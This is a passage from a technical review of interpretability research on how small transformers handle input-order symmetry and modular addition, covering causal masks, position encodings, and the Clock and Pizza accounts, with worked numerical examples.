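| 3 5 = | ln 3 for the first token | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| 5 3 = | ln 3 for the first token | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 |

An attention map of one prompt therefore does not reliably show whether a head is symmetric. The head is symmetric in the first two rows even though its attention is uneven, and it is not symmetric in the last row, where it splits its attention evenly.

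*On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (Cirrincione, 2026) proves a version of this for any number of layers. Without a position signal, every layer has the equivariance described earlier. Swapping a and b in "a b =" swaps their outputs, but "=" stays where it is, so its output doesn't change. Cirrincione states the theorem for every transformer without a position signal, but the proof requires that attention scores depend only on the tokens, and a causal mask makes them depend on position as well.

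### What a position signal changes

Many small models, including the addition model of Nanda and colleagues, add a position vector to each token's vector. This can affect both how much a head attends to a position and what it copies from there. Let w be the weight on a when a comes first, and w′ the weight on a when it comes second. Let u_a and u_b be what the head copies from the two token vectors, and q₁ and q₂ what it copies from the two position vectors. Subtracting the output for "b a =" from the output for "a b =" gives

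difference = (w − w′)(u_a − u_b) + (w + w′ − 1)(q₁ − q₂)

The token-vector term is zero if the weight stays with the token (w = w′). The position-vector term is zero if the weight stays with the position (w + w′ = 1), or if the head copies the same thing from both position vectors. A head that always attends evenly meets both conditions on the weights. This fits the earlier proof by Urrutia and colleagues that only a head with even attention can be both fully positional and fully symbolic.

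A head can be symmetric despite a position signal if it attends equally to both inputs, or if it ignores position both when attending and when copying. A layer can also be symmetric when its heads are not. If one head reads only the first input, another reads only the second, and both copy in the same way, the sum of their outputs is the same in either order.

Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, used one basic design for modular addition, subtraction and multiplication. The model has one layer, and its learned position vectors let it distinguish (a, b) from (b, a), which subtraction requires. Modulo 7, for example, 3 − 5 is the same as 3 + 2, so a model could subtract by relabelling 5 as 2 and then adding. To do this, it has to distinguish the second number from the first. Since the design allows this distinction, it doesn't force addition to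 be symmetric.

When such a model learns to add two inputs, a and b, telling them apart does little to reduce its training loss. Cirrincione proved that, under certain conditions, the position vectors with the lowest possible loss are all different. One condition is that swapping any two positions makes the predictions worse. Addition doesn't meet this condition because swapping a and b leaves the sum unchanged.

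In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found that small transformers usually needed less training data for symmetric operations than for similar ones where order matters. For example, x² + xy + y² needed less data than x² + xy + y² + x. They suggested that a transformer can easily learn a symmetric function by ignoring the position vectors. A model that treats both orders alike also learns the answer for (b, a) when it learns the answer for (a, b). If the training set contains a random half of all pairs, it includes the swapped version of about half of the test pairs.

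However, Power and colleagues' models had two layers and a causal mask, so ignoring the position vectors would not by itself have guaranteed symmetry.

### How the causal mask reveals order

Under a causal mask, b can attend to a, but not the reverse. With one layer, this makes no difference at "=", which comes last and attends to both. But with a second layer, "=" can attend to vectors that already depend on the order of a and b. Irie (2025) explains in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* that this is why a model with several layers can do without positional encodings while a one-layer model can't.

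In this invented example, the tokens start as the plain numbers 3 and 5, and "=" starts at 0. Each layer has one head, which attends evenly to the numbers it can attend to, copies them unchanged and adds the result to the residual stream. There is no position signal, and we again ignore attention to "=".

| Prompt | First number after layer 1 | Second number after layer 1 | "=" after layer 1 | "=" after layer 2 |
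| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 5 = | 3 + 3 = 6 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 4 | 4 + 7.5 = 11.5 |
| 5 3 = | 5 + 5 = 10 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 4 | 4 + 8.5 = 12.5 |

The two orders give the same result at "=" after one layer but different results after two. After the second layer, the first number counts 1.75 times and the second only 1.25 times, because the first also reaches "=" through the second position. Without the mask, the answer would be 12 in both orders. Uniform attention in every layer therefore doesn't guarantee that order has no effect when one input can also reach "=" through the other's position.

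Irie reports that language models with 12, 24 and 42 layers worked well without positional encodings, so trained models can use this signal. Zuo and Guerzhoy (2024) also argue in *Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers* that the mask must be responsible. They suspected that residual connections help by making the vectors at each position more likely to keep representing that position, but they found no definitive evidence for this.

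### Reading the answer from the second input

A one-layer model can also distinguish the two orders if it gives its answer at b's position instead of at a separate "=" token. In the table, the second number's position holds 9 for "3 5" and 7 for "5 3" after one layer. The head adds 4 in both cases, but the residual stream already contains the second number. In a real model, the query also comes from that number, so the attention weights can change.

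Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) used a model of this kind in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*. It has one causal layer, no positional encoding and no "=" token. Its input is a, an operation symbol and b, and it predicts the result modulo 97. It learned subtraction, where order matters, as well as addition and multiplication, so this architecture doesn't force symmetry on addition either.

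Furuta and colleagues then froze parts of a trained model and reused them for another operation. Embeddings learned for addition sped up learning subtraction, and vice versa. When they froze the rest of the network instead, moving between addition and subtraction was difficult. They suggest that the two operations have similar embeddings but quite different algorithms. The evidence for different algorithms is weak, though, because a frozen network trained on subtraction also had trouble when reused for subtraction.

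The answer can be symmetric even when the model gives it at b's position. Suppose the head in the example gives all its attention to the first number. The second position then holds 5 + 3 for one order and 3 + 5 for the other, which is 8 both times. Uneven attention produces the symmetry here because the residual stream already holds the second number and the head adds the first.

### Trained models that treat their inputs alike

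The model that Yu and colleagues trained to add the first three of ten inputs is a simple case of learned symmetry. Its learned position vectors would have let it weight the three inputs differently, but it gives each a weight of one third, and its prediction error is close to zero. The head therefore outputs an average, which the MLP after it has to turn into a sum. Swapping two of the first three inputs leaves the average unchanged, but swapping the first with the seventh usually changes it.

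With a single head and fixed weights, only equal weights can solve this task. If the weights were 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the inputs 1, 0, 0 and the inputs 0, 2, 0 would both give 0.5, although their sums are 1 and 2, and no later step could separate them. Training produced the symmetry in this case because any other fixed weights lose information that the answer depends on.

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, studied a case without such an obvious reason for equal weights. Their data consists of groups of three tokens in random order. One token, the parent, is plus or minus with equal probability. The other two, its children, each match the parent's sign with a probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the group's context. Each of the three contexts has its own set of tokens.

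After seeing two tokens, the model has to predict the third. If each child matches the parent 80 percent of the time and both children are plus, the odds that the parent is plus are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, a probability of about 94 percent. If the children disagree, the probability is 50 percent whichever one is plus, so the order of the two tokens carries no information.

The researchers trained 45 models, each with two layers, one head per layer and 4,051 parameters. The models have position signals and a causal mask, and they make the prediction at the second token's own position, so they can use all the ways of detecting order described above. The researchers swapped the first two tokens and measured the change in predicted probabilities by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. The change was within the range of the models' ordinary prediction error. Flipping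 the sign of the parent, which should affect the prediction, changed it by up to 0.56, roughly ten times that error.

For each model, the researchers chose one context and removed the training signal for predicting the parent after both children, so part of the test used predictions the model had never been trained to make. Swapping the tokens still had little effect in that context. If a model had only memorised the right answer for each order, its predictions for the two orders would have had no reason to match there. However, the models' predictions were less accurate in these cases, so requiring the effect of a swap to be "within the range of error" is a looser standard.

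Patching showed that only one of the two attention layers was useful in each model, the first in 31 models and the second in 14. That layer's attention pattern depends on position, not on which tokens are present. Mohammadpour and Franke then described the residual stream just after this layer as a constant plus one contribution from each token. This description fit almost perfectly, leaving almost nothing that depended on the combination of the two tokens.

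The two contributions were also nearly equal in size. On average, each was 0.54 to 0.57 times as large as the same token's contribution when that token appeared alone. A plain sum would give 1 and an average would give 0.5, so the model roughly averages the two tokens. Symmetry also requires the two contributions to point in the same directions. These directions matched closely, except for one that carried very little of the content. Before the working layer, the second position already held the second token but almost nothing from the first, so attention has to add more of the first token to balance them, as in the example where 5 + 3 equals 3 + 5.

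A toy model of two-digit subtraction handles order differently. It has one layer and four heads, and it outputs a sign and then a size, so "46 − 16 =" gives "+ 30". Swapping the inputs flips the sign but keeps the size. When the model predicts the size, the query comes from the sign token it has just written. After a plus, one head attends to the first number and another to the second. After a minus, the two heads swap targets, so one head always reads the larger number and the other always reads the smaller one.

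Setting these two heads' attention weights to exactly 0 or 1 and removing the other two heads' attention slightly reduced the loss over all 10,000 problems, from 0.0181 to 0.0168. This simple description of the attention is therefore enough for the task. The model must use the order of the inputs to compute the sign, and it then uses the sign to cancel the order's effect on the size. Each of the two heads attends to the same number in either position, so the MLP receives nearly the same information for 46 − 16 and 16 − 46.

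### Has the model learned that order doesn't matter?

Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, tested whether small networks trained on a mathematical operation also learn its general properties, such as commutativity (a + b = b + a). Their commutative examples were cyclic groups, which amount to addition modulo some number. For the main tests, they trained five transformers on addition modulo 100, using 80 percent of the 10,000 possible pairs. These models are larger than most in this literature, with four layers, eight heads per layer and vectors of 1,000 numbers.

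The first measure was symmetric consistency, which is how often a model gives the same answer to both orders of the inputs, right or wrong. It included only pairs with both orders in the test set, which would be about 200 pairs with a random split.

This measure is weak because a model can get both orders of a sum right without treating them as related. A model that answers every test sum correctly has a symmetric consistency of 1, even if it is only a lookup table with separate entries for 3 + 5 and 5 + 3. A partly trained model that gets 60 percent of sums right, with independent mistakes, will still get both orders right 36 percent of the time.

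Kvinge and colleagues therefore compared symmetric consistency with equal-value consistency, which is how often a model gives the same answer to two sums that should be equal, such as 3 + 5 and 2 + 6. A lookup table with random errors should score about the same on both. At the start of training, both were high because the models gave the same wrong answer to almost everything. Both then fell, but equal-value consistency fell much further. As the models learned the task, both rose towards 1, and symmetric consistency rose faster.

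While the models were still making mistakes, they were better at matching mirrored sums than other equal sums. Kvinge and colleagues take this as possible evidence of a separate mechanism for commutativity. But some of the advantage may come from the architecture. They point out that 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 use the same token vectors, apart from the position signal, while 2 + 6 uses different ones. A transformer could therefore give similar outputs for mirrored sums before it has learned anything about addition.

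#### Numbers missing from training

For a harder test, the researchers removed from the training data every sum containing a chosen number, then checked whether the models at least gave the same answer to both orders of those sums. Symmetric consistency fell early in training, as before, but this time it did not recover. It stayed above 1 percent, the level expected if a model picked each answer independently and at random from the 100 possibilities.

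That baseline is easy to beat, since a model that picks each answer independently from only five options, all equally often, would give the same answer to both orders 20 percent of the time. The failure to recover is more informative. A model that couldn't detect order would give identical answers to both orders even for a number with a completely random vector. The trained models didn't do this, so whatever symmetry they had learned depended at least partly on the numbers they were trained on.

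#### Similar internal vectors

The researchers also used cosine similarity to compare the models' internal vectors for pairs of sums. In models that performed well, the vectors for mirrored sums were more alike than those for other pairs with the same answer. This makes a pure lookup table less likely, because a table could work without storing mirrored sums close together. But mirrored sums contain the same two tokens, so vectors that recorded only which numbers were present would also be more alike. A model trained on subtraction would be a useful comparison, because mirrored subtraction problems contain the same tokens but usually have different answers.

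Kvinge and colleagues conclude that the models learn "some notion of commutativity" but that it is not robust. They consider each test fairly weak on its own and rely on the combined results. They found that the mathematical structure they could detect varied between training runs, even with identical settings. In the tests, the same models showed no sign of having learned that adding zero leaves a number unchanged, and they could not apply that rule to numbers missing from training.

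#### Does symmetry come before accuracy?

In *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, Hwang and Park (2026) make the stronger claim that learning a task's symmetries is what allows a model to move from memorising its training examples to solving new ones. They measured how far a model was from symmetry by comparing its predicted probabilities on related inputs, such as a + b and b + a. In their account, the model first memorises the training data, then becomes more symmetric as its test accuracy rises, and only later arranges its embeddings into a regular shape.

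They ran each task 20 times with different random seeds. Only runs whose symmetry violation fell below a certain level reliably reached perfect test accuracy. The lookup-table objection applies here too. A model that becomes confident and correct on both input orders must also become more symmetric, so symmetry and accuracy would rise together even if symmetry played no part in the learning.

Hwang and Park have better evidence. When they encouraged symmetry during training, the models generalised sooner. This suggests that symmetry can help a model learn, but it doesn't show that models trained without this encouragement learn in the same way. Some of the benefit may come from letting each training sum also count as the sum with its inputs swapped.

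### Exchanging what the two routes carry

Most of these tests compare outputs or internal vectors without intervening on the routes from the inputs to "=". A patching experiment could test those routes directly. The following design is a proposal, not a published experiment:

1. Run "3 5 =" and "5 3 =", and save the keys and values that each head uses at the two input positions.
2. Run "3 5 =" again, but in one chosen head, let "=" read the keys and values saved from "5 3 =".
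3. Compare the whole output with the original, and repeat for other heads, layers and pairs of numbers.

Changing only some of the heads is important because if "=" received the saved keys and values in every head and layer, the result would be identical to running "5 3 =", and any accurate model would pass. Changing one head mixes the two orders in a way that no ordinary prompt does.

Two invented one-layer models show what the test could reveal. Each has two heads and adds their outputs to get the answer. In one model, each head averages the two inputs. In the other, head 1 reads only the first input and head 2 reads only the second.

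| Model | Normal run | Head 1 exchanged | Both heads exchanged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each head averages both inputs | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Each head reads one input | 3 + 5 = 8 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 3 = 8 |

Both models have perfect swap symmetry, but only the averaging model has symmetric heads. In the other, the exchange produces the wrong answer, 10, because "=" receives the 5 twice and never the 3. A model that had memorised each order separately would have no stored answer for the mixture, so its output would probably be harder to predict. The distinction also matters for modular addition, where two proposed algorithms, the Clock and the Pizza, differ in how evenly the output responds to small changes in the two inputs.

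A head that does nothing would also pass, so the experiment needs a comparison run with keys and values from a prompt with a different answer, such as "3 9 =". If that changes the output and the mirrored prompt doesn't, the head affects the output and its effect doesn't depend on the order of the inputs. Another comparison could use "2 6 =", which has the same answer but different inputs. Kvinge and colleagues measured equal-value consistency for the same reason. The usual recovery score doesn't work for swapped inputs because there is no difference to measure. Total variation distance, which Mohammadpour and Franke used for their swaps, would detect changes too small to alter the answer.

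A second version would exchange only the values and keep the attention weights from the original run. This would distinguish heads that attend evenly from heads whose weights follow the tokens. The earlier head with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 writes 3.5 in either order. With its values exchanged and its weights frozen, it would write 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 3 = 4.5. This change would show that the head's symmetry depends on the weights moving with the tokens, not that the head is sensitive to order.

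## Modular addition: competing accounts of a symmetric computation

Researchers disagree about what attention carries to the final position when a small transformer learns to compute a + b modulo p. In the Clock account, attention helps multiply the two numbers' vectors together, while in the Pizza account it only averages them and the MLP does the rest. In both accounts, the model represents each number the same way.

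### Numbers on a circle

On a 12-hour clock, five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Adding angles gives the same result. The 9 is at 270 degrees, and five hours add 150 degrees, for a total of 420. That is the same direction as 60 degrees, where the 2 is.

A model can do this for any p by placing each number t at the point (cos wt, sin wt), where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is the frequency. Consecutive numbers are neighbours on the circle if k is 1, and 14 steps apart if k is 14.

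Nanda and colleagues found circles like these in the embeddings of their model for p = 113. They split the embedding table into waves of different frequencies and found only six of noticeable size. Later parts of the model used five of these frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Removing those five reduced the model's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

### The Clock: adding angles

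In the Clock account, the model finds the angle of the sum with two identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Every term multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. The model then scores each possible answer c by comparing its angle with the angle of the sum:

score of c = cos(w(a + b − c))

On a single circle, the right answer scores 1, but some wrong answers score almost as high. With p = 113 and k = 14, the highest-scoring wrong answers are off by 8 and score 0.998. If we add the scores from all five circles with equal weights, the right answer gets 5 and those wrong answers get 1.40.

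A weighted sum of these five cosines explained 95 percent of the variance in the trained model's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those scores with this formula, the loss on new addition problems fell by about 80 percent.

Attention can multiply because its weights depend on the inputs. Suppose a head at "=" copies u_a and u_b from the two numbers and gives them attention scores s_a and s_b. If the scores are close together, the weight on a is about ½ + (s_a − s_b)/4, and the head writes approximately

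(u_a + u_b)/2 + (s_a − s_b)(u_a − u_b)/4

The first part is a plain average. Expanding the second part gives the products s_a u_b and s_b u_a, among other terms. If the attention score of a number t is cos(wt) and the head copies (cos wt, sin wt), the second entries of these two products sum to sin(w(a + b)), one of the two quantities the Clock needs. Swapping a and b reverses the sign of both brackets, so the head's output stays the same.

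In this approximation, a head whose attention varies outputs an average plus some products. Nanda and colleagues attributed only part of the multiplication to attention. They wrote that the attention and MLP layers compute the identities together. In their account, two of the four heads approximately compute such products, and the other two mainly enlarge the input embeddings.

### The Pizza: averaging

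Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, proposed a method that doesn't need products. The average of the two points on the circle is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The average therefore points in the direction of half the sum's angle, or in the opposite direction if the cosine in front is negative. The average's distance from the centre is the size of that cosine. Here are four sums on a 12-hour clock, where the answer 2 is at 60 degrees.

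| Inputs | Answer | Direction of the average | Distance from the centre | Direction doubled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 30° | 1 | 60° |
| 9 and 5 | 2 | 210° | 0.5 | 60° |
| 10 and 4 | 2 | none | 0 | none |
| 9 and 3 | 0 | none | 0 | none |

All averages with the same answer lie on one line through the centre. The points closest to each line form a pair of opposite slices, hence the name. To get the answer, the MLP has to double the angle, which also makes the two opposite directions equivalent. The score becomes

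score of c = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

An MLP that replaces negative numbers with zero can easily compute absolute values, so it can roughly double an angle using |cos t| − |sin t|, which is close to cos 2t. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out how trained models double the angle more accurately. Each neuron responds most when the average points in a particular direction, and it raises the scores of answers at twice that angle. The neurons' directions are spread almost evenly around the circle, so the sum of their outputs approximates an integral proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). In the model they studied most closely, the approximation error was 3 to 5 percent.

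The last two rows of the table show the method's weakness. When two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, their average is at the centre, so it doesn't determine the right answer. If p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the factor in front can still be as low as 0.03 for p = 59.

Using several circles helps when the factor on one of them is close to zero. One of the models that Zhong and colleagues trained had circles with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For two inputs that differ by 10, the factors on these circles are 0.93, 0.03 and 0.13, so the model can still get the answer from the first circle.

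### Equal answers, unequal gradients

Swapping a and b changes neither the Clock score nor the Pizza score, so a test of commutativity can't distinguish the two methods, even if the model passes it perfectly.

Both xy and (x + y)² stay the same when x and y are swapped, but only (x + y)² is always equally sensitive to both inputs. At x = 3 and y = 5, a small increase in x raises xy at a rate of 5, while the same increase in y raises it at a rate of 3. For (x + y)², both rates are 16. Swap symmetry requires the two rates to trade places when the inputs do, but it doesn't require them to be equal.

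The same difference appears in the gradients of the two scores. The Pizza score depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, so its gradients with respect to the embeddings of a and b are identical. For the Clock, these gradients are unit vectors at angles w(c − b) and w(c − a), respectively. Their cosine similarity is cos(w(a − b)), which is 1 only if a and b are equal.

Zhong and colleagues turned this into a measure called gradient symmetricity, the average cosine similarity between the two gradients over many combinations of a, b and c. An exact Pizza scores 1, and an exact Clock scores 0 because cos(w(a − b)) averages to zero over all pairs.

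To compute their second measure, distance irrelevance, they take the standard deviation of the correct answer's score among inputs with the same difference a − b, average it over all differences, and divide by the standard deviation over all inputs. The result is 0 if a − b fully determines the score, as in an exact Pizza. In an exact Clock, the correct answer would have the same score for every input, leaving no variation to measure, so a trained Clock's distance irrelevance depends on its deviations from the exact algorithm.

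### Constant and learned attention

In 2023, Zhong and colleagues tested how attention affects which method a model learns. They trained small transformers on addition modulo 59, using 80 percent of the pairs. The models had no causal mask and gave their answer at the position of b, though versions with an "=" sign behaved very similarly. The researchers replaced each matrix of attention weights M with

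αM + (1 − α)J

where J consists entirely of ones. If α is 1, attention works normally. If α is 0, every position always gets a weight of 1, and attention can only add.

They first compared two one-layer models, one from each end of this range.

| Measure | Constant attention | Learned attention | Exact Pizza | Exact Clock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% | 100% | 0% |
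| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0 | undefined |

The model with constant attention was close to an exact Pizza. The other was clearly not a Pizza, but its gradients were more alike than an exact Clock's would be.

With only one circle at a time kept in the embeddings, the constant-attention model was 32.8 percent accurate and failed completely at certain differences between a and b, as the Pizza account predicts. The learned-attention model's accuracy did not depend on the difference. For the constant-attention model, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the remaining scores and the Clock formula about 75 percent.

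The researchers then trained many one-layer models with α between 0 and 1. At a width of 128 (the length of the vectors), models with a low α mostly behaved like the Pizza and those with a high α mostly like the Clock, with a clear transition between the two. In wider models, the transition came at a higher α. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but does less for attention, because an attention weight is still a single number.

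The type of attention did not fully determine whether a model learned the Pizza algorithm. At a width of 1,024, several tries produced a model with fully learned attention that had a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 99.5 percent, well within the Pizza range. In another model with learned attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded.

These comparisons also covered only models with circular embeddings, which were a minority of the trained models. About 34 percent of the one-layer models that reached perfect accuracy on new sums had circular embeddings, as did between 6 and 12 percent of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the researchers did not work out how those models add.

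### Clock-like scores without multiplication

A model's scores can look like the Clock's even when its attention can't multiply its inputs. Yip and colleagues fixed every attention weight at one half, so attention could only average the inputs. The Clock formula still fitted their main model's scores better than the Pizza formula did, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86.

They traced this to a second, weaker wave in most neurons, at twice the neuron's main frequency. On a circle with twice the frequency, a and b are at the angles 2wa and 2wb, so their average already lies along the direction w(a + b) and needs no doubling. The average equals cos(w(a − b)) times the unit vector in that direction. The model subtracts a multiple of it from the Pizza score, which gives

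score of c = (|cos(w(a − b)/2)| − r cos(w(a − b))) · cos(w(a + b − c))

where r is the relative strength of the second wave. Suppose r is ½. The bracket is then 0.5 for equal inputs, 0.71 for inputs a quarter of the circle apart, and 0.5 for opposite inputs. Without the second wave, the three values would be 1, 0.71 and 0. The second wave helps most where the Pizza is weakest, and it hides much of the dependence on a − b that is supposed to identify the Pizza.

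Zhong and colleagues had noticed the same extra circles, which they called accompanying pizzas. They considered the circles unimportant to the final predictions because their constant-attention model kept 99.7 percent accuracy without them. Keeping only one circle in the embeddings also removes its companion, which probably explains why the Pizza formula fitted so well in their test.

### A disc in both models

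In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argued in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* that constant and learned attention lead to the same representation. They examined the numbers that reach the MLP's neurons, before the MLP replaces the negative ones with zero. These numbers reflect attention's output more directly than the final scores do.

Their argument starts from a formula for a single neuron:

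N(a, b) = cos(wa + φ_L) + cos(wb + φ_R)

The two phases, φ_L and φ_R, determine which values of a and b the neuron responds to most. If they are equal, the formula expands to

N(a, b) = (cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

All neurons with the same frequency then use the same two sums, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. These are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's average, and over all pairs of inputs they fill a disc. If the two phases are independent, the neurons depend on cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb separately. These four numbers trace a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Adding the coordinates for a to those for b maps the torus onto the disc.

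If attention produced the Clock's angle sum, the result would be neither shape. The points (cos w(a + b), sin w(a + b)) depend only on the sum, so they form a circle with no points inside it.

The researchers downloaded the trained Clock and Pizza models released by Zhong and colleagues and examined the neurons for one frequency in each. In both models, two directions explained more than 99 percent of the variance, and the points formed a disc. For comparison, the researchers trained a network without attention that concatenates the two embeddings instead of adding them. Its points formed a torus, and four directions each explained about a quarter of the variance.

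### Hundreds of trained networks

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained networks of four kinds on addition modulo 59. Two were transformers, one with constant and one with learned attention. The other two had no attention and either added the embeddings or joined them end to end. There were 703 networks of each kind, or 2,812 in total. (The main text could be read as giving 703 as the total, but two appendices say that it is the number for each architecture.)

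For each neuron, the researchers recorded the inputs a and b that produced the strongest response. A neuron with equal phases responds most strongly when a and b are equal. In both kinds of transformer, most neurons peaked when a and b were equal or close to equal, though some peaked when they were further apart.

The researchers compared the kinds of network using maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is 0 if they are identical. For the inputs with the strongest response, the discrepancy between constant and learned attention was only 0.0237 in a figure caption but 0.0338 in an appendix. The table uses the appendix's numbers, which are best compared within a column.

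| Networks compared | Inputs with the strongest response | Distance irrelevance | Gradient symmetricity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant and learned attention | 0.034 | 0.208 | 0.775 |
| Constant attention and added embeddings | 0.097 | 0.753 | 1.273 |
| Learned attention and added embeddings | 0.124 | 0.708 | 0.969 |
| Learned attention and joined embeddings | 0.172 | 1.099 | 1.236 |

The first column supports the claim by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues that the two kinds of attention produce nearly the same representation. The last column is harder to reconcile with their conclusion that the two kinds are very close under all the measures, because they label the difference in gradient symmetricity "very strong" in their table. They are right, however, that neither of the 2023 measures separates every network with constant attention from every network with learned attention.

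They attribute the remaining difference to learned attention acting as a weak nonlinearity. In the networks with learned attention, a few neurons contained a term that depends on a + b, as the Clock requires, in addition to the two separate waves. This fits the approximation above, in which a head delivers an average plus some products. The average seems to dominate, but the products are not always zero.

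A network can also have both a disc and unequal gradients, because the two measures cover different inputs. The disc describes the 3,481 pairs of actual numbers, while a gradient describes small changes in any direction, including those that turn a number's embedding into a vector that no number has. Attention may respond to those changes differently for a and b, even if this rarely affects real sums. A more direct test would be to freeze a trained Clock model's attention weights at their averages and see which sums it still gets right.

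### What the reply assumes

The formula for a neuron comes from earlier work by the same group. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) found that it described first-layer neurons well across many architectures and training settings. The theorem about the disc and the torus also assumes that the model uses one embedding table for both inputs and that training draws the two phases from the same continuous distribution.

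The formula has no products of a and b, so it rules out the Clock from the start, and the theorem by itself can't be evidence against the Clock. That evidence comes from how well the formula fits trained neurons and from the discs in the plots. The theorem gives an exact disc only if the phases match exactly. In networks with learned attention, they match closely but not exactly.

The formula seems to conflict with Nanda and colleagues' finding that products of waves describe most neurons well. Part of the conflict may arise because the formula describes a neuron's input, while Nanda and colleagues studied its output, after the MLP had replaced negative numbers with zero. That step creates products from a sum, much as squaring x + y creates the term 2xy.

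A related abstract, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, states that both architectures contain both patterns. The first layer has neurons like the Pizza's, and the products associated with the Clock appear in later layers and in the scores. If so, the Clock is a reasonable description of the model's final result but a poor description of what attention delivers.

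The group also changed its description during 2025. McCracken and colleagues still treated the Clock and the Pizza as very different circuits that use the same general method. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of numbers close together on its circle, and the model combines several frequencies to find the one number that fits them all. The number of frequencies it needs grows only logarithmically with p. In the December paper, the group says the circuits' internal representations are also equivalent.

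The large comparison used a different optimiser and other training settings from the 2023 experiment, so it is not an exact repeat. The released models are a closer match, but the published plots show only one frequency from each. Zhong and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but their distinction is still in use. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a paper on modular multiplication, describes the Clock and the Pizza as separate algorithms in reviewing earlier work, and notes the 2025 attempt to unify them.

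### Heads that trade places

Modular addition has a second symmetry besides swapping the inputs. Adding 1 to both inputs adds 2 to the answer. This symmetry can't distinguish the two accounts either, because the shift leaves a − b unchanged and moves a + b and the correct answer by the same amount.

Ông and Bökman (2026) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs When Enforcing Correct Data Symmetries in Multi-Head Self-Attention* that if an attention layer has such a symmetry, its heads must together compute the same function after a particular change to every head's QK and OV matrices. Let P be the matrix that turns each number's vector into the next number's. Changing the matrices in this way has the same effect as shifting all the inputs with P and undoing the matching shift in the output.

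With at least three tokens, this is possible only if the changed heads are the original heads in a different order. Heads with identical QK matrices count as one cluster. Only the sum of a cluster's OV matrices matters, and clusters whose sum is zero can be ignored. A shift therefore permutes the clusters. No single head has to be symmetric, just as two heads that each read one input can together produce an output that doesn't depend on the order of the inputs.

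The theorem constrains the addition model of Nanda and colleagues, which has four heads and p = 113. Because 113 is prime, repeated shifts either leave a cluster where it is or move it through 113 different places. Four heads can't fill 113 places, so each cluster would have to be symmetric by itself. The shift doesn't affect the "=" token, so "=" would have to give all numbers in the same position the same attention score. The attention weights would then be the same whatever the numbers were, as they are in the Pizza.

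In the trained model, however, the attention from "=" varies periodically as *a* changes. The attention layer is therefore not symmetric in the theorem's sense, although the model's answers follow the symmetry almost perfectly. The theorem covers only the attention layer, and the MLP may compensate for the asymmetry.

Ông and Bökman also tested whether this structure appears in training. They trained a single attention layer with 32 heads and no MLP to turn three numbers, a, b and c, into b + c, c + a and a + b modulo p. When they trained it only to give the right answers, it learned the task without becoming symmetric. The task uses only the vectors for the p numbers, but the symmetry has to hold for every possible vector.

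They then added a penalty for breaking the symmetry, measured on random vectors. With p = 24, the QK matrices of 12 heads formed a ring that the shift rotates, and the layer answered every test question correctly. With p = 17, accuracy on new sums was 95 percent, and most of the heads formed a ring of 17 approximate clusters. Another eight heads formed a separate ring, which would be impossible under exact symmetry because each ring would have either 1 or 17 members.

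The penalty alone was not enough, because without the addition task the heads' OV matrices often shrank to zero. A layer could also form the structure without learning to add. For p = 15, a ring of 15 clusters formed from 26 heads, and the layer got every training example right but none of the new sums. Ông and Bökman take this as a sign that the structure comes from the pressure to be symmetric and not from the task.
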